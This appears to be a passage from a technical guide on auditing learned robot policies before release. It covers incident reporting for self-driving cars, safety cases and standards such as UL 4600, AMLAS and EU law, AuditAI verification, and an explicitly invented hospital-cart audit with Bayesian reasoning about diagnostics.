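Mandatory crash reporting brings some events to light quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But officials still depend on what companies choose to explain. By the morning after the San Francisco collision, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play a video and let it "speak for itself". According to the law firm that investigated for Cruise, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly in three of the meetings.

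Outsiders played a large part in exposing the school-bus violations, which were not crashes. NHTSA opened its first investigation after a media report about a car in Atlanta, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded violations there. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, cites 19 cases the school district documented by late November, more than the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report. The two counts cover different places and may use different criteria, but the gap is a reason to seek records that the developer doesn't control.

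Hospital carts, warehouse robots, humanoids and household arms have no public record as detailed as the one for self-driving cars. NHTSA's reporting order covers only vehicles on public roads. American employers must report deaths, amputations and other severe injuries at work, whether or not a robot was involved, but that rule does not cover a cart that delivers medicine to the wrong ward or nearly hits a patient. In a home, the owner may be the only witness. Waymo also owns all the cars in its recalls and can collect their data, whereas a company that sells its robots may learn only what customers choose to share.

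The absence of published incidents is very weak evidence that an indoor robot is safe. An auditor told that a model has had no incidents should ask how many hours it has run, in what kinds of buildings, and who would have recorded a failure.

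## Combining the evidence in a release decision

An auditor has to decide whether the trial results, probe readings and incident records together justify release. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have long based such decisions on a safety case, and several standards now call for one when a product contains a learned model.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from a claim about a particular use, such as "this cart is acceptably safe to carry medicine between the second-floor wards during the day". The team splits this into smaller claims, for example that the cart doesn't hit people and doesn't hand medicine to the wrong ward, until evidence can support each one directly. The team also has to explain why the smaller claims together are enough to establish the large one. If nobody has considered that the cart could tip over on a ramp, the large claim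 can be false even when all the smaller ones are true.

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine a step in a safety argument. Suppose the developer claims that the cart stops for people, and the evidence is that it stopped in all 300 staged crossings. One doubt is about the claim itself, since a patient who has fallen may lie below the sensor's view. Another is about the evidence, if the testers always pushed the dummy across at the same speed. A third is about whether the evidence supports the claim, because a dummy on a rail may be a poor stand-in for a person with a walking frame. For each doubt, the developer has to find more evidence, change the robot, restrict its use, or record a risk that a named person has accepted.

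A safety case can create false assurance, because the people who write it usually want the product released. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after some thirty years of flying. An auditor should therefore look first at the list of doubts. If it is short, or the developer has answered every item with the same simulator score, the case is probably weak.

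### What the standards ask of a learned model

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, who criticised the Cruise car's behaviour before its crash. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, including whether the training data covers the intended conditions. The developer must also choose indicators that would show, once the product is in service, that an assumption in the case was wrong. The standard does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular tests.

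ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a component failing, such as the Cruise car's misjudgement of where the pedestrian lay. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a camera-based model, they would search for conditions that trigger errors, such as glare on a wet floor.

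ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI system, control over its data, verification, an assurance argument and monitoring after release. Both ISO documents cover road vehicles, so the maker of a hospital robot would use them by choice.

The AMLAS method gives more detailed instructions for the learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats justified confidence in that component as a core part of the system's safety case. The University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes six stages, with ready-made argument patterns, that each produce evidence for the case: the team defines what the system needs from the component, writes safety requirements for it, manages the data,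 trains the model, verifies it, and integrates it into the product. The requirements centre on performance and robustness. For example, one might state that the component must detect a trailing drip line from three metres away in ordinary corridor light.

That requirement suits an object detector, because a tester can compare the detector's output with the scene. It is a poor fit for a navigation policy that turns pixels straight into waypoints, because the waypoints don't show whether the policy detected the drip line. The developer can write a requirement for the robot's movement instead, such as stopping before the line, but the tester then has less information about why a run failed.

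None of the four documents appears to require inspection of a network's activations before release. A developer may offer probes or attribution maps as evidence, but would have to argue that they are reliable enough to support the claim being made.

### The position in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an autonomous mobile machine to work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. Software that performs a safety function must also allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

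One clause, among the rules on ergonomics, comes close to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must indicate to its operators "what it is going to do and why" in a form they can understand. A cart could probably comply by displaying "turning left, corridor blocked" on a screen. The clause doesn't require anyone to check that the message reflects the computation behind the turn, and the navigator that writes a sentence for each move shows how easily a message can misrepresent that computation.

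According to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery. Two of them cover machine-learning systems with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a policy with frozen weights counts. If a conventional laser scanner stops the cart when someone is in the way, the manufacturer may also avoid the question by arguing that the navigation policy ensures no safety function.

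The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The Omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, points out that the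 effect will depend on what the Commission writes. As of August 2026, there were no harmonised AI standards to help manufacturers show compliance with the Machinery Regulation.

The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A policy meant only to make deliveries has no safety purpose, but it could still qualify because of what happens when it fails. A manufacturer who relies on the scanner would have to show that the policy's failures don't endanger anyone while the scanner works.

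The AI Act's transparency rules require developers to let users interpret a system's output and use it properly. Developers can do that with good instructions and clear displays, so neither law currently requires interpretability as researchers use the term.

### AuditAI and verified ranges

An early proposal went further than testing and tried to prove that a model meets a written specification. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, call their method AuditAI. Each "unit test" has the form

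F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x with eᵢ(x) in Sᵢ, where y = f(x)

Here f is the model, x is an image, and eᵢ extracts one meaningful property from it, such as the angle of a face. Sᵢ is the range of values the test covers for that property, and F is zero or negative when the output is acceptable. In one example, a classifier that detects eyeglasses must give the same answer for a face turned by up to 30 degrees as for the same face seen from the front.

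The method proves this without trying every angle by calculating upper and lower limits for the numbers in each layer, given the permitted range of inputs. If even the worst output within the limits is acceptable, the specification holds for the whole range. A small turn of the head changes many pixels, which makes limits calculated from pixels too loose to be useful. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore varied the encoded property instead of the pixels, after training the classifier together with an image-generating model that shared its encoder. On ImageNet photographs, the resulting model tolerated changes 25% larger, measured in pixels, than a model with pixel-based certified training, at the same verified accuracy of 88%.

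The user receives a sheet with the verified range for each property and can check whether a new image falls inside it. The proofs cover small variations around individual training images, but the sheet gives one wide range calculated from their average and spread, so a new image inside that range has no proof of its own. The proofs also begin after the encoder, so they don't rule out an encoder that misjudges the angle.

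Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on X-rays, faces, towers and everyday photographs. Applying it to a robot would be harder because each action changes the next image, and an existing VLA would need retraining with the shared encoder. A sheet that states the conditions an audit covered is still worth adopting, even if only tests support it.

### An invented audit of a hospital cart

This example and its numbers are invented. A 60 kg cart delivers medicine on two floors of a hospital. A nurse says "take this to the blood bank, past the lifts, second door on the left", a speech recogniser turns the words into text, and a VLN policy chooses waypoints from one camera. A laser scanner that works independently of the policy cuts the motors when something enters the space ahead. The developer gives the auditors the weights and a description of the training data. Before the first run, they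 agree on this plan.

| Claim | Trial | Perturbation | Internal diagnostic | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It completes the task | 300 spoken errands, counting a success only within 1 m of the right door | New speakers and starting points | Probe that reads the destination | 95% interval extends below 90% |
| It copes with expected changes | 100 matched pairs of runs per change | Night lighting, smeared lens, parked beds, speech through masks, reworded directions | Failure detector | Success falls by more than 10 points under any change |
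| It succeeds for the right reasons | 20 runs for each suspicious cue | Moved objects, swapped signs, "third door" for "second door" | Attribution map with an erasure test | Cart follows a moved cue in more than 2 of 20 runs |
| Its failures are tolerable | Staged crossings and obstructions with dummies | Frozen camera, lost network, slow remote operator | Failure monitor, compared with a stopwatch | Forceful contact with a dummy, or medicine released on the wrong ward |

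*Completing the task.* The cart succeeds in 285 of 300 errands, with a 95% confidence interval of 92% to 97%. The errands use only 60 routes, and runs on the same route tend to have similar results. Accounting for this widens the interval to about 91% to 97%, so the cart passes. In 12 successful runs, however, the probe indicated the wrong destination. Either the probe is unreliable or the cart was repeating learned routes regardless of the room named. The auditors repeat the 12 runs from the same starting points but name a different room each time. The cart goes to the new room in all 12, so they attribute the disagreement to the probe and stop using it as evidence. If the cart had kept going to the old rooms, that would have counted against the third claim.

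*Coping with changes.* Night lighting lowers the success rate by 2 points and masks lower it by 4, but a smeared lens lowers it by 24, which blocks release. The developer adds a program that compares successive images to detect a smear and stops the cart until someone cleans the lens. The auditors test the program with smears the developer has not seen, and the success rate among the runs it allows to continue is within 3 points of normal.

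In another condition, with beds parked in the corridor, the failure detector raises an alarm in 30 of 100 runs, but only 6 runs fail. To check whether the other alarms are false, the auditors move the beds 20 cm closer together, and success falls to 70%. The alarms had indicated that the cart was near its limit, so the safety case now includes a minimum corridor width.

The auditors check whether the cart succeeds for the right reasons. As it drives to the pharmacy, the attribution map highlights a yellow waste bin beside the door. When the auditors move the bin to a neighboring door, the cart goes to that door in 14 of 20 runs. When they move a chair of similar size instead, the cart goes to the wrong door once. The result blocks release, and the developer retrains the policy with bins in many places. Because retraining changed the weights, the auditors also repeat the earlier trials.

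After retraining, the cart ignores the moved bin in all 20 runs, but the map still highlights it. With only 20 runs, the true rate of following the bin could still be as high as 14%, and the policy might rely on the bin only when the sign isn't visible. So the auditors half cover the sign and move the bin again. This time the cart follows the bin in 6 of 20 runs. If it hadn't followed the bin in any of them, the auditors would have recorded the highlight as unexplained and given it little weight.

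Retraining the model again might only teach it to rely on a different shortcut instead of the bin. The developer instead puts a printed code on each door and keeps the drawer locked until the cart has scanned the code for its destination. The cart may still go to the wrong door, but it can no longer release medicine there. The auditors test the lock separately and accept the remaining wrong turns because they only cause delays.

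The auditors can't show by trial alone that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, because by the rule of three that would take about 30,000 runs without serious harm. So their argument has to rest on the scanner and the cart's speed. The scanner watches a flat plane 15 cm above the floor. It stops the cart for a standing dummy and for one lying down, but it misses a tray that sticks out from a trolley at waist height, and the cart knocks the tray into a seated dummy. This blocks release until the developer adds a second sensor at that height and lowers the top speed.

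The monitor predicts failed runs with an AUROC of 0.82, but elapsed time alone reaches 0.80, so the auditors leave the monitor out of the safety case. The monitor also raised no alert when the cart parked across a fire door after a correct delivery. Its training labels had counted such runs as successes, so the developer relabels them, and the auditors add fire doors to the list of places where the cart may not stop.

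The auditors then recommend release in stages. For the first 600 runs, a member of staff walks beside the cart, and every intervention counts as a failure. If none of these runs causes harm or would have done so without intervention, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.5% per run. The cart then works alone on one floor, by day and at reduced speed. At 200 runs a day, 6,000 runs without harm take a month and lower the bound to 0.05%, which would still allow one harmful event every ten days. The later stages therefore rely on the speed limit, the sensors and the door codes as well as the run count.

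### What a clean diagnostic is worth

The map in the example revealed a real shortcut, but a tool can also miss one or flag a sound policy. Bayes' rule shows how much the tool's result should change an auditor's mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that a policy depends on a shortcut. The tool flags 80% of policies that do and 20% of those that don't. Among 100 such policies, the results would be as follows.

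| | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 40 policies with a shortcut | 32 | 8 |
| 60 sound policies | 12 | 48 |

Of the 56 policies with a clean result, 8 have a shortcut, so the chance falls from 40% to 14%. Of the 44 flagged policies, 32 have one, which raises it to 73%. With S for a shortcut, the calculation for a clean result is

P(S | clean) = P(clean | S) P(S) / P(clean) = (0.2 × 0.4) / 0.56 ≈ 0.14

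If the tool is no better than chance and flags half of each group, 20 of the 50 policies it does not flag have a shortcut. This is the same 40% rate the auditor started with, so the official-looking report adds no evidence.

The answer depends heavily on the tool's true error rates. If it catches only 40% of shortcut policies, 24 of the 72 policies it passes as clean have a shortcut, or 33%. A team that assumes the tool catches 80% would estimate the risk at 14%, less than half the true figure. A clean result from a second tool with the original error rates lowers the 14% to 4% if the two tools err independently. If both tools use the same activations and miss the same policies, the second adds nothing.

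No published study appears to have measured these two rates for robot policies in a blind audit. The experiments with planted viewpoint shortcuts come closest, but the experimenters set no threshold for a flag and knew which cue to look for. Until someone measures the rates, auditors can only guess what percentage to attach to a clean result.

A flag is useful even without known error rates, because the auditor can check it. Moving the bin took an afternoon and settled whether the cart followed it. The auditor can't check a clean result this way, because it doesn't identify anything specific to test.

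### Whether to require internal evidence

The argument for requiring internal evidence is that every released model will face situations nobody has tested. Perturbation tests help only with cues that someone has thought of. Inspecting the network may suggest others, and after an update it may also reveal a changed computation before a rare failure occurs. For example, a jump in the number of cars that registered themselves as blocking a school bus might have revealed such a change. A legal requirement would also give outside auditors access that most companies now refuse, and give developers a reason to build models that are easier to inspect.

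Those who would rely on behaviour can reply that society already accepts many things on trial evidence alone. Regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They can add that the developer controls much of the harm directly. A cart's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a cart moving at 1 m/s needs 80 cm to stop. At half that speed it needs 28 cm and carries a quarter of the energy. These figures hold whatever the network has learned, provided that the scanner detects the person in time. Staged release then provides evidence from the actual building, which no simulator or probe can. A compulsory interpretability test with unknown error rates could make matters worse, because a pass would invite a hospital to relax the speed limit.

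Much of the disagreement depends on whether each serious harm has a barrier independent of the policy. The hospital cart has one for collisions and another for wrong deliveries, so an unexplained policy is tolerable there. A kitchen arm that someone asks for a drink has no obvious barrier against handing over bleach, since a scanner can't detect a wrong grasp. In that case, why the policy selects an object matters a great deal, but present tools are too unproven to establish this. When the policy is poorly understood, keeping the bleach out of the arm's reach is therefore a better response than accepting a clean map.

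For now, there is a stronger case for requiring developers to give auditors the weights, training-data records and decision logs than for requiring the policy to pass an interpretability test. Auditors could use that access to follow up leads like the yellow bin. A pass requirement would need error rates for such tests, which don't yet exist.

### What voids an audit

An audit covers a specific set of weights on a specific robot in a specific place. When one of these changes, some of the evidence no longer applies, though some may still hold. For the cart, the auditors could list in advance which evidence each change would affect.

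| Change | Evidence that lapses | Smallest sensible recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Every result that depends on the weights, including probes, maps and alarm thresholds | All errands and perturbations, with the old version run alongside |
| New camera or mounting | Navigation trials, lens tests and alarm thresholds | Errands and sensor tests, since the laser scanner's own tests still stand |
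| New building | Success rate, shortcut tests and false-alarm rate | Local errands, a new search for misleading cues, and accompanied runs |
| New speech recogniser | Tests of spoken directions | Recorded ward speech through both versions, then a sample of errands |

Retraining needs the most work. The auditors should run the old and new policies on the same errands and compare their individual failures as well as their averages. Both policies could succeed in 285 of 300 errands but fail on entirely different ones, and a new failure may be more dangerous than the one it replaced. The simulator can change too. Lai and colleagues list simulator drift and version control among the problems of maintaining robot benchmarks, so the auditors should rerun the old policy in the updated simulator before they attribute a different score to the new policy.

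Changes at the site can affect the safety case even when the cart has not been updated. A hospital may repaint a corridor, move the pharmacy or hire a new remote operator without the developer hearing of it. The safety case therefore needs a named person on site who knows its assumptions, and a rule for what the cart does until the change is reviewed, such as staying out of the repainted corridor.

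The legal triggers are narrower than the technical ones. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or further measures for stability or strength. A planned retraining could invalidate every trial in the cart's audit without meeting that definition. The EU's amended AI Act uses a broader test, a significant change in design, for high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin. The Act does not specify whether new weights in the same network count as such a change.

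The Machinery Regulation helps establish whether the audited version is the one in use. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and logs of safety-software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. A navigation policy that the manufacturer classes as having no safety function might be exempt from both rules, so the hospital should write the same requirements into its contract.
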